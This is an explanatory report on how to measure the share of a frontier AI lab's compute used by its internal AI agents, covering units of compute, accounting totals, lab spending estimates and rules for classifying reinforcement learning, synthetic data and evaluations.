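# How much of a frontier AI lab's compute its own AI agents use

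## What a frontier lab uses its compute for

A frontier AI lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models of its day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Each has a large but limited amount of computing power, or compute, which it divides among training new models, running experiments and answering customers' requests. Since about 2025, the labs have also used compute to run AI agents that do part of their own research and engineering. These agents are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. How much of a lab's compute do they use, and is that amount a good guide to how much of the research they are doing?

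### Three ways to count compute

AI chips are processors that do enormous numbers of simple sums at the same time. A language model is, in essence, a very large set of numbers, and both training it and running it come down to multiplying and adding them, so a lab needs AI chips for both. The leading ones, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), include Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the industry's chips, spending and models.)

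The basic unit of compute is the operation, a single addition or multiplication. Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip from 2022, can in theory do 1,979 trillion operations a second, or about 7 × 10<sup>18</sup> an hour, at the low precision that is sufficient for AI work. Real jobs run fewer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

Chip-hours are easier to record. A chip-hour is one chip for one hour, but a count can include either the hours chips worked or the hours they were reserved. The difference matters because a reserved chip that sits idle does no operations. Some chips also do more computation per hour than others, so chip-hours are usually converted into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts a newer Nvidia GB200 as 2.53 H100s and an Amazon Trainium2 as about two thirds of one. This conversion can change the agents' share substantially.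 Suppose a lab has a thousand H100s and a thousand GB200s, all busy, and its agents use all the H100s and none of the GB200s. The agents then use half of the chip-hours but only 28 percent of the compute in H100-equivalents.

The third unit is money. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies, so most of their compute can be measured by what they pay for it. Dividing that spending by the rental price of a chip gives the number of chips. To estimate how much compute Anthropic had at the end of 2024, Epoch AI used a spending rate of about $3.58 billion a year and a price of about $1.95 per H100-equivalent hour. At that price, one H100-equivalent cost about $17,000 for the 8,760 hours in a year, so the spending would have been enough to rent about 209,000 of them.

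Dollar figures for compute are hard to compare for two reasons. First, the price of computation keeps falling, so a dollar buys more of it in later years. The H100 cost six times as much as Nvidia's flagship chip of 2016, but Epoch AI calculates that it does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Second, a lab can value its agents' work at what the chips cost it or at the API price, which is what an outside customer would pay for the same output, and the two can differ greatly.

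### From the first experiment to the customer

A new model begins as many small experiments. A researcher with an idea, such as a change to the way the model learns or a different mix of training text, tries it first on a small model, where a failed test uses little compute. Ideas that work are tested again at a larger size. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that the final training run, which produces the released model, makes up less than half of what a lab spends on research compute. The work before that run includes experiments at various scales, generating synthetic data (text that a model writes for another model to learn from), and training entire models that the lab never releases.

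The final run starts with pretraining. The model processes a huge body of text, split into tokens that average about three quarters of an English word, and repeatedly predicts the next token. The training program compares the predictions with the real text and adjusts the model's numbers to make later predictions slightly better. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips.

A pretrained model can continue a piece of text but is not yet much use as an assistant. The training that follows is called post-training, and its fastest-growing part has been reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, often many times, and a program or a second model scores the attempts. The training program then adjusts the first model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

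The balance between these two stages has shifted toward post-training. Until about September 2024, most language models had 100 times as much pretraining as post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The methods behind reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, then made extra post-training more worthwhile. Epoch AI illustrates the change with round numbers for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, assuming $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance on top of only $20 million of pretraining. Labs responded by scaling up post-training, at a rate that Epoch AI did not expect to last much more than another year.

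Reinforcement learning also makes agents' compute harder to count, because it blurs the usual distinction between training and inference, which is running a trained model to produce output. The model has to run to make its attempts, so part of its training is itself inference. In a raw count of tokens, those attempts can look much like the work of an agent fixing code. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for public reporting of how labs use their compute, puts both under "internal inference".

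Evaluation comes next, though labs do it throughout development. In an evaluation, the model answers questions or works through tasks, and a grader scores the results. Researchers end small experiments with evaluations to find out whether the idea worked. During large training runs, labs either pause training to run evaluations or run them alongside it, partly to catch unsafe behaviour early. Most of the compute in an evaluation is again inference.

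Last, the lab serves the model to customers, through its own apps and an interface that other companies' software can call. The lab trains each model once but serves it for as long as people use it, and each token a customer sends or receives uses a little compute.

A lab has several models in progress at any time. While customers use the current model, the lab may be training its successor and testing ideas for the one after that in small experiments, all on a shared pool of chips. The lab can quickly move much of that pool from one use to another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an example. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure computers after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. Other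 models took up about 85 percent of that loss, so the total barely changed. Chips freed from one project seldom stay idle for long, and the same is true of chips that a lab might give to agents or take away from them.

### One task, and the two places it uses compute

An ordinary chatbot exchange is short, with a person asking a question and the model answering it. An agent is a model that can use tools and is allowed to keep working. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes agents as working independently for minutes or hours, using tools and trying again as results come in. An internal agent works for the lab's own staff. OpenAI's is Codex and Anthropic's is Claude Code, and both companies also sell them.

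In an invented but ordinary case, a researcher wants to know whether a small model learns better if the training program makes smaller adjustments to it near the end of training. She types a two-sentence request to an agent. The agent finds the training program in the lab's code and reads the settings of the last similar experiment. It changes perhaps thirty lines and runs a quick check that nothing crashes. Then it submits the job, requesting 64 chips for six hours.

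The job goes to the cluster scheduler. A cluster is a large group of chips that can work together, and the scheduler is the software that queues jobs, assigns chips to them and records who used which chips. When 64 chips come free, the job starts and trains two small models, one with the change and one without. The agent waits, perhaps checking occasionally that the run is working properly. Six hours later it compares the two models' results and writes the researcher a paragraph with a chart.

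An agent works in a loop. The model reads everything in the task so far, as tokens, and writes more tokens, including a command such as "open this file". Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. One task can repeat this loop hundreds of times. An agent may also start other agents and give them parts of the work, which each of them does in its own loop.

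The task uses compute in two ways. The first is internal agent inference, which means running the model behind the agent as it reads code, writes the change and interprets the result. The second is an agent-launched run, the job itself, which reserves 64 chips for six hours, or 384 chip-hours.

The compute an agent uses for inference need not be related to the compute used by the jobs it starts. A thirty-line code change can start a five-minute test on one chip or a month of training on ten thousand, and the agent would use about the same amount of inference in either case. The two amounts also depend on the agent to different degrees. If the researcher had written the thirty lines herself, the job would still have used 384 chip-hours, and only the agent's inference would have been avoided. But an agent that makes experiments easy to set up may lead her to run five instead of one, in which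 case four of the jobs exist because of the agent. A single figure for "compute used by agents" that combines the two amounts is almost impossible to interpret.

Records can separate an agent's inference from the job the agent launches. Dean and Larsen propose a database that gives each its own entry, with a pointer to the other.

Real tasks follow the same pattern, some on a larger scale. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's model, a little text about the problem and access to the cluster. The agent worked through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that was causing the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that such work would normally take two or three days.

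In another case from the same source, a group of agents carried out a whole research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each team was scored on how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling of performance it closed. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97 percent over 800 hours of combined working time. The agents designed every experiment, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The project used about $18,000 of compute, or about $22 for each hour an agent worked. Anthropic does not separate the cost of running the agents from the cost of their experiments.

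### Why anyone wants to know the share

If AI systems come to do most of the work of improving AI, progress could speed up a great deal, and the people who check that work could fall behind. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes both possibilities and says the evidence on how far automation has gone is poor. Benchmarks mostly test programming, which is only part of research, and a high score does not show what happens in a working lab. Surveys of staff are easy to run, but people are unreliable judges of how much faster a tool has made them.

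Compute looks more promising because the records largely exist already. A lab has to track which jobs ran on which chips to run its cluster and pay its bills. Chan and colleagues list the distribution of compute among the measures of automation that a company could track relatively easily. The hope is that somebody could divide the compute used by agents by the total and learn how much of the lab's research AI is doing.

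It makes some economic sense to separate the compute that runs agents from the compute that runs experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes progress in AI software as the product of two inputs. Researchers supply ideas and the code to test them, and research compute runs the tests. Neither input is much use alone, because researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and without researchers there is nothing worth running. Agents turn compute into labour, since the chips that run them do work that a lab once had to hire people for. Chips that run experiments serve the same purpose as before, whether a person or an agent starts the experiment. A rising share of compute for agents might therefore be a sign that AI is taking over the researchers' part, or it might mean only that agents have become more expensive to run.

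Until recently, outsiders had almost no data to test this. In September 2026, OpenAI published measurements of how heavily its research staff use agents. Later that month, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* described how the company allocates its compute.

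## The total: research compute and customer serving

The percentage of a lab's compute that agents use depends on which total is used, and there are three reasonable totals. All compute covers everything the lab's chips do. Research compute covers building and studying models, including training, experiments, evaluations and the agents that help with them. All inference covers running models for customers and for the lab itself. An agent inference share is the compute that runs the agents divided by any of these totals. It does not count experiments the agents start as agent compute.

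### One lab, three shares

Suppose a lab has 100,000 identical chips, all of them busy. It uses 30,000 to serve customers and 70,000 for research. Of the research chips, 50,000 train models and 7,000 run agents for the research staff. The other 13,000 run other kinds of inference, such as generating a model's attempts during reinforcement learning and its answers in evaluations. Customer serving, agents and this other inference together use 50,000 chips. The agents use 7 percent of all compute, 10 percent of research compute and 14 percent of inference compute.

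These shares can change even when the agents' work stays the same. The table shows how they change if the lab rents another 30,000 chips, either because customer demand has doubled or to start a new pretraining run.

| Total | Agents' share at the start | After customer demand doubles | After a new pretraining run starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute | 7% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Research compute | 10% | 10% | 7% |
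| All inference | 14% | 8.8% | 14% |

Research compute is the best of the three for judging how far AI has automated research, because a rush of new customers does not affect it. It still changes whenever a large training run starts or stops. A lab would also have to leave out agents that do other work, such as fixing the customer app or drafting contracts, before dividing by it.

All compute is a cruder total to measure against, but an outsider can check it against a bill. All inference is the least dependable total because labs can disagree about what counts as inference. If the invented lab counted the 13,000 chips it uses for other inference as training, the agents' share of inference would rise from 14 to 19 percent. Readers likewise can't learn much from Anthropic's own figure of 12 percent, for one week of July 2026, without knowing the total it is a share of.

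### Anthropic's filing

The most useful public figures on a real lab's total come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26, which contains the accounts a company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission before offering shares to the public in the United States. In the six months to June 30, Anthropic had compute and infrastructure expense of $8.945 billion and revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

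*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of that compute went to research and development and estimates that less than a third served customers. In dollars, less than about $3 billion went to serving customers and more than $4.5 billion to research. Research may have been close to $6 billion, but the compute that didn't serve customers was not necessarily all for research, since sales and finance staff use compute too. On these figures, one percent of the half-year total is about $89 million, and one percent of research compute is between $45 million and $89 million.

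Any split between research and customer serving depends on how the lab assigns shared costs. A block of chips reserved for a training run clearly belongs to research. Storage, networking and spare capacity are harder to assign, as are chips that serve customers at busy hours and run experiments at quiet ones. For example, a lab might use 70 of every 100 chips for research and 20 for customers, and keep 10 on standby for busy periods. Customers then account for 22 percent of the cost if the lab divides the standby chips in proportion to use, or 30 percent if it assigns them all to customers. Both rules are defensible, and both results fit the description "less than a third".

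Anthropic amended its first filing a week later to add the third quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported revenue of $17 billion and a return to an operating loss. Compute and infrastructure expense for July to September was $9.863 billion, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. Average spending on compute rose from about $1.5 billion a month in the previous six months to $3.3 billion, so the agents' compute in July has to be compared with a total from July.

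*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amended filing also disclosed $895.4 billion of compute commitments. These are promises to pay for capacity, much of which the company does not yet have, so the figure cannot be used as the total when calculating its agents' current share of compute.

Epoch AI has used the new figures to extend its record of lab spending. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter spending at close to $40 billion on an annual basis, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. Epoch AI puts it at $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. The 2025 figure comes from press reports, but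 OpenAI's leaked accounts for that year give it some support. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors), they show costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier.

### How the split has moved

The first detailed estimate of how a frontier lab divided its compute was for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI started from figures that OpenAI showed investors that September and that journalists later obtained. These were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. But OpenAI was amortizing its research compute, meaning it spread the cost over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. That makes $5 billion for research and training together, and $6.8 billion including inference.

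This estimate assumes OpenAI spread the cost over two years. If it had used three years, the $1 billion would represent $3 billion of spending, and research and training would be $6 billion. The investor figures also included a forecast for the last quarter of the year.

Estimates for other labs and years use the same broad categories. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI took its figure of $4.1 billion for research compute from a press report on training costs. It estimated inference spending from a reported gross margin of 40 percent, which on revenue of $4.5 billion implies that serving customers cost $2.7 billion. Epoch AI treated all of that cost as compute. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, are more reliable because both companies published accounts when they sold shares in January 2026.

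| Lab and period | Research compute | Serving customers | Research as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | over $4.5 billion | under $3 billion | over 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
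| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The share of OpenAI's compute that went to research fell by about a third in a year while its customer business grew. If agents had used a constant 7 percent of OpenAI's total compute, their share of research compute would have risen from 9.5 to 14 percent without any change in how the researchers worked. Anthropic's research share seems to have held steady or risen, but the comparison is loose because the 2025 figure comes from press reports and the 2026 figure from a filing.

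Only a small share of research compute goes into the training runs that produce released models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's final runs in 2024 cost about $500 million in total, or a tenth of its spending on research compute. It estimated the cost of each run and added them up. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it multiplied the likely number of chips (40,000 to 100,000 H100s) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the hourly price of a chip ($1.50 to $3).

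To check whether OpenAI was unusual, Denain and Wu then compared the research compute in MiniMax's and Z.ai's accounts with the estimated cost of training the models each company released about a quarter later. Final runs made up 9.6 percent of research compute at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. A single video model, Hailuo 02, accounted for about 40 percent of MiniMax's training cost, and without the Hailuo models the company's share falls to about 12 percent.

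Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to use a higher percentage of their research compute for final runs, since they can copy what already works and skip many of the experiments. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle it. Taking final runs out of the total would barely change the agents' share. If final runs were a tenth of research compute at the invented lab, excluding them would raise the agents' share from 10 percent to 11. Most of the total goes to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models, which is also the work research agents are most likely to be involved in.

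### Chips at each lab

Epoch AI has also estimated how many H100-equivalents five labs had available for research and inference at the end of 2024 and 2025. Three of the five (Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, which was called xAI before SpaceX bought it) belong to much larger companies.

| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90 percent range for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
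| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 635,000 | 0.59 to 0.79 million |

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 1.74 million chips at the end of 2025, based on OpenAI's disclosure that its data centers had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts. To convert power into chips, Epoch used the power that each type of server needs and assumed that OpenAI bought the same mix of chips Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gave a similar figure of 1.64 million. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, when spending gave 506,000 chips and power gave 384,000.

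The figure for Anthropic also starts from electricity. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, and Epoch AI allowed a wide margin of error because the number came from a competitor. Some independent evidence supports the estimate. A campus in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic held about 470,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Anthropic rented many more chips elsewhere.

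The estimate for DeepMind starts with all the chips Google owns, nearly 5 million H100-equivalents. About 69 percent of them were probably installed and running, and DeepMind's share of those was perhaps 46 percent, which gives DeepMind a total of 1.58 million H100-equivalents. The 46 percent figure involves a lot of guesswork and could be anywhere from 32 to 67 percent. Meta's total is hard to estimate for a similar reason, because Meta uses many of its chips to recommend posts and advertisements.

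This uncertainty would carry over into any estimate of the agents' share. If DeepMind's agents used exactly 100,000 H100-equivalents, their share would be 10 percent at the low end of Epoch AI's range for the lab's total compute and 4 percent at the high end.

All these totals are also a year old. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, May 2026) cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each reach 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Because newer chips do more work per unit of electricity, that would mean about four times as much compute as a year earlier.

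### Where the agents would appear in the accounts

Companies normally group costs in their accounts by purpose, with separate lines for cost of revenue (what they spend to deliver the product they sell), research and development, sales, and administration. An agent's compute should therefore be classified by the work the agent does. Compute for an agent that edits training code would count as research, compute for one that answers customers' support questions would probably count as cost of revenue, and compute for one that helps the finance team would count as administration. A lab's spending on internal agent inference could thus be split across several lines, alongside much larger costs on each.

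SpaceX's share-offering filing, which is more detailed than most, reports infrastructure and cloud computing separately under research and under cost of revenue. According to Epoch AI, the research line grew by $1.44 billion in 2025 and the cost-of-revenue line by $412 million. The cost of an agent that writes code for SpaceXAI's researchers would presumably be in the research line, along with the cost of experiments and of the buildings that house the chips. The cost-of-revenue line is also a poor measure of the cost of serving AI customers, because SpaceX's AI business includes the social network X, which has heavy traffic.

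Google's accounts are even vaguer. Much of DeepMind's research spending seems to fall under "Alphabet-level activities", a line of $16.76 billion in 2025 that also covers philanthropy and some legal costs. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separated training compute from research compute in its 2024 figures, or which category it counted a model in when its own staff were using it.

A lab could produce a separate figure by recording which requests came from its own staff, which is easy enough if they use separate accounts, and calculating the cost of the computing those requests used. Without that record, it might count the cost of agents that run on the same servers as customers' requests as a cost of serving customers, and never reclassify it. Accounting rules do not require a separate line for internal agents, and none of these labs has published one in its accounts.

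### When dollars, chip-hours and operations disagree

How Anthropic's total compute compares with OpenAI's depends on the measure. Anthropic's cloud spending in 2025 was about 42 percent of OpenAI's, but by the end of the year its data centers had roughly three quarters as much power. Epoch AI's chip estimates put Anthropic's compute at 68 percent of OpenAI's. Timing may explain part of the gap, since a lab that expands late in the year ends it with many chips it has hardly paid for yet. Anthropic also uses more of Amazon's and Google's own chips, which tend to be cheaper than Nvidia's.

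Labs pay very different prices for an hour on an H100-equivalent. DeepMind may pay less than a dollar, because Google designs its own chips and doesn't have to cover a cloud company's profit margin. Anthropic paid about $1.95 in 2024. In 2026, Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, which is about $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour if they are Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as seems likely. Demand for chips pushed hourly rental prices up by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026.

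Prices can differ as much within one lab. Anthropic's third-quarter bill included about $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost more than its long-term contracts. Suppose a lab spends half its budget on short-term chips at twice the hourly price of the others, so that they supply a third of its chip-hours. If agents account for 10 percent of the budget, they use 13 percent of the chip-hours when they run entirely on the cheaper chips, and less than 7 percent when they run entirely on the expensive ones. A lab can avoid this mismatch by charging every team the same average price, but an outsider would need to know that it had done so.

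Owning chips also changes when a lab records their cost. A lab that rents chips records the cost as it uses them, while an owner spreads the purchase price over several years as depreciation. SpaceX spent about $6 billion on its first large data center in 2024. Over a six-year life, that is about $1 billion a year, although the chips could do as much work in their first month as in any later one.

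Counting operations instead of chip-hours could also change the agents' share considerably, because some jobs use chips much more efficiently than others. In their cost estimates, Denain and Wu assumed that pretraining achieves 15 to 35 percent of a chip's theoretical speed. They assumed a lower range for reinforcement learning, since much of it is inference, which uses chips less efficiently. If agents take 10 percent of a lab's chip-hours and run their chips at 10 percent of theoretical speed, while everything else runs at 30 percent, the agents perform less than 4 percent of the operations.

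Chip-hours best measure what the agents displace, because a chip running an agent cannot train a model at the same time, however few operations it performs. Dollars better measure what the lab was willing to pay. Operations are useful for comparing training runs, but they understate the agents' importance to a lab that is short of chips.

### Idle chips and other people's chips

Epoch AI counts the chips that a lab has available and does not estimate how many are busy. If 15,000 of the invented lab's 100,000 chips were idle at a typical moment and its agents still used 7,000, the agents would be using 7 percent of the available chips and 8.2 percent of the busy ones. Experiments waste a good deal of capacity through failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. Serving customers also requires spare chips, because a lab must be ready for its busiest hour.

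Spare capacity also makes the agents' compute use harder to interpret. Agents that run at night on chips held for daytime customers add to the chip-hours used, but they cost the lab almost nothing extra and take no compute away from research. The same number of chip-hours during a shortage could mean researchers had to wait to run their experiments.

A total based on chip purchases would introduce a different error. It would include chips that are not yet running, which would make the agents' share look too small, especially at a company that is expanding quickly. Installation typically takes weeks or months after delivery, and Epoch AI estimated that of about 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025, only 12 to 16 million were running.

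Companies also rent chips to each other. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, its first large data center, and part of a second one, for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in the two data centers by mid-2026, but Epoch AI estimates that only about 1.1 million were still available to SpaceXAI. If SpaceXAI's agents used 55,000, that would be 5 percent of the chips the lab could use and 3.9 percent of those its parent owned. The rented chips belong in Anthropic's total, and including them in SpaceX's as well would count them twice.

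The hardest compute to classify is what other companies use to serve a lab's models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their clouds. Anthropic pays for that compute and counts all the revenue, and the compute was probably about a tenth of the lab's total in 2025. Until 2026, by contrast, OpenAI took 20 percent of the revenue when Microsoft hosted its models and did not pay for the chips. Including those chips could raise OpenAI's total by up to a quarter, which would lower an agents' share of 7 percent to 5.6 percent. A good argument for leaving them out is that OpenAI could not have reassigned them to research or to its own agents.

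## Which computing counts as used by internal agents

The agents' share of a lab's compute depends as much on what the lab counts as agent compute as on the total it divides by. A model may fix a bug because a researcher needs the program to work, because the lab wants to train the model on the attempt, or because someone is testing how well the model fixes bugs. The chips do the same kind of work in each case, so the lab has to decide which of these uses count toward the agents' share.

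### GovAI's seven categories

In a paper from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, Chan and colleagues propose that an AI company track how many computing operations it uses for each of seven activities: pretraining, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experimentation, internal inference and external deployment. Mid-training comes between pretraining and post-training and uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data. External deployment means serving customers. Internal inference covers models that the company runs for itself, and they give coding and research agents as examples.

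Compute is expected to shift toward internal inference as AI takes over more of the research. Comparing internal inference with external deployment helps separate automation from ordinary growth. If a lab doubles its chips and uses twice as many for both agents and customers, it may simply have grown. If the agents' compute doubles while the customers' compute stays the same, the lab has probably changed how it works.

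Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison can mislead. A lab whose investors want more revenue may move chips from its own agents to customers. A more efficient model may also do the same research with half the compute, so internal inference would fall even though AI does as much of the work as before.

Chan and colleagues rate the metric's feasibility as "moderate to high", because companies probably have most of the records already and reserve hardware for pretraining months ahead. The main work left is sorting the records, and they suggest using one automatic classifier to label the jobs on a cluster and another to label the logs of agents and chats.

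They rate its sensitivity as "high", meaning that companies would be reluctant to share the results. A full breakdown would show competitors how much compute a company has and how productively its researchers use it. In 2024, many labs stopped publishing even their pretraining compute.

The seven categories sort compute by activity rather than by who started it, so an experiment counts as experimentation whether a person or an agent submitted the job. There is no category for idle chips or for AI systems that monitor agents. It is also unclear from them whether a model's attempts during reinforcement learning count as post-training or internal inference. Two labs could both fill in the seven categories honestly and report very different figures for internal inference.

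### Two shares

An exact definition needs three quantities, all in the same unit and for the same period:

- A is internal agent inference, the compute that runs the lab's internal agents.
- L is the compute used by agent-launched runs, the training, evaluation and other experimental jobs that those agents submit to the lab's computers.
- T is a stated total, such as research compute.

The two shares are then:

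agent inference share = A ÷ T

agent-directed share = (A + L) ÷ T

An internal agent uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks for the lab's own staff. A includes the compute used for everything the model reads and writes during those tasks, but not the compute used for the experiments. L includes all the compute used by each job an agent launches, however little the agent did to set it up. The definition of L needs a further rule to decide who launched a job that a person requested and an agent submitted.

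The invented lab from the previous section had 70,000 research chips, and 7,000 of them ran agents. Suppose those agents had also submitted the jobs running on another 14,000. The agent inference share of research compute would be 10 percent, and the agent-directed share would be 30 percent. If one agent then submitted a training run that used another 20,000 of the research chips, the agent-directed share would rise to 59 percent, while the agent inference share would stay at 10 percent.

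Reporting both shares separates the two inputs in Tadepalli's model of AI progress, research labour and the compute used to test ideas. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure that 12 percent of its AI research and development compute went to "AI-driven" work. That phrase alone could describe either share.

Applying these definitions takes judgement. Westover and Sheffield (2026) faced a similar problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, where they tried to define the compute that makes AI more capable so that companies or governments could limit it. They argue that a definition should be simple enough for reasonable experts to agree on how to apply it, and that it should still work if companies relabel their activities to escape it. Both tests are useful here. They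 also prefer to count too much rather than too little, which makes sense for a limit but not for a measure of automation, because an inflated share would mislead readers as badly as one that was too small.

### Attempts during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the hardest case to classify because it runs agents on a large scale without producing finished research. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how labs place models in "environments", which are practice versions of real workplaces, such as a copy of a food-delivery website or a software project with a code editor and tests. The model uses tools and works through many steps, as it would for a researcher. The infrastructure behind Kimi, a Chinese family of models, can run more than 10,000 such environments at once. Harder tasks usually need more attempts, and therefore more compute.

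A model's attempts at coding tasks in training are not research, as the way labs make the tasks shows. Kourabi and Patel expect labs to use a process like that of SWE-rebench, a public collection of tasks. Its developers started with about 450,000 changes to projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code. They kept a change only if it solved a clearly described problem and if at least one of the project's tests failed before the change and passed after it. This left 21,336 tasks. A model that completes one has repaired something a person already repaired, so the attempt helps train the model, but nobody installs the model's repair.

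A lab should therefore count attempts during reinforcement learning as training, not as internal agent inference. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly calls reinforcement learning the second stage of training, after pretraining, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. If an internal agent submitted the reinforcement learning run, the whole run, including the attempts, counts as agent-launched and raises only the agent-directed share.

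The main argument for counting the attempts as agent use is that they contribute to AI research by helping to build a better model. But pretraining does that too, and it would be odd to call pretraining the work of an agent. Dean and Larsen group the attempts with coding agents, which suits their aim of tracking all the compute that makes AI more capable. Grouping them this way to measure automation would mix a model's practice with work that researchers would otherwise have to do.

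This choice can change the share several-fold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the lab with 70,000 research chips now uses 28,000 of them for reinforcement learning. Of these, 21,000 generate attempts and 7,000 adjust the model. Another 7,000 run agents for researchers, and the remaining 35,000 do other research.

| What the lab counts as agent compute | Chips | Share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
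| Agents working for researchers | 7,000 | 10% |
| Those agents and the attempts | 28,000 | 40% |
| Those agents and all reinforcement learning | 35,000 | 50% |

Counting the attempts can also make the reported share fall when agent use rises. Suppose the lab finishes a large reinforcement learning run, leaving only 7,000 chips generating attempts, while its researchers double their agent compute. The agents' share should rise from 10 to 20 percent, but if the lab counted the attempts, it would report a fall from 40 to 30 percent.

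The size of the error would vary between labs. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel estimated that the Chinese developer Qwen was spending about 5 percent as much compute on post-training as on pretraining. OpenAI had used the same pretrained model for 18 months and improved its products through post-training alone. Counting the attempts might barely change Qwen's figure but could multiply OpenAI's, which would make the two figures useless for comparison.

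The boundary is less clear when a lab trains a model on problems the lab actually wants solved. A model might practise by speeding up the lab's own training code, and an engineer might adopt the best result. Picking the one useful attempt out of thousands and reclassifying it would be impractical, so the simplest rule is to classify each job by its main purpose when it started. A lab could abuse this rule by calling its research agents' work training. Reporting the computing used for these attempts on a separate line would limit the damage, because readers who disagreed with the classification could add it to the total for internal agents.

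The same rule covers work that later becomes training data. If an agent fixes a bug for a researcher and the lab trains its next model on the record of that work, the original work still counts as internal agent inference. Dean and Larsen's proposed database would show whether each piece of inference feeds into training, so a lab could track the reuse without counting the work twice.

### Synthetic data and evaluations

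Compute used to generate synthetic training data counts as research compute, but not as internal agent inference. In a typical job, a model might rewrite ten million web pages as questions and answers. Researchers won't read most of the results, and the job is closer to preparing training material than to doing a task for somebody.

Agents can still be involved in making the data. Suppose a researcher asks an agent for a set of programming exercises. The agent writes a program that has a second model insert errors into working code, tries it on twenty examples, and submits a job to make 100,000 more. The compute that runs the agent while it writes and tests the program is internal agent inference. The large job is an agent-launched run, even though most of it is inference by the second model. If the researcher had submitted the same job by hand, it would count toward neither share.

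Automated evaluations need a similar rule, because many now test models as agents. Kourabi and Patel describe GDPval, an OpenAI evaluation with more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations. In one task, the model prepares a tax return for an invented person. The lab uses the tax return only to measure how well the model did. The compute used in an evaluation, including by any model that grades the answers, should therefore count as evaluation. If an agent submitted the evaluation, it also counts as an agent-launched run.

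But an agent that designs a new evaluation, or reads the results and summarizes them for the research team, is working for the staff, so its inference belongs in A. A lab can keep the two apart fairly easily if evaluations run as separate jobs with their own records.

### Monitors and agents that start other agents

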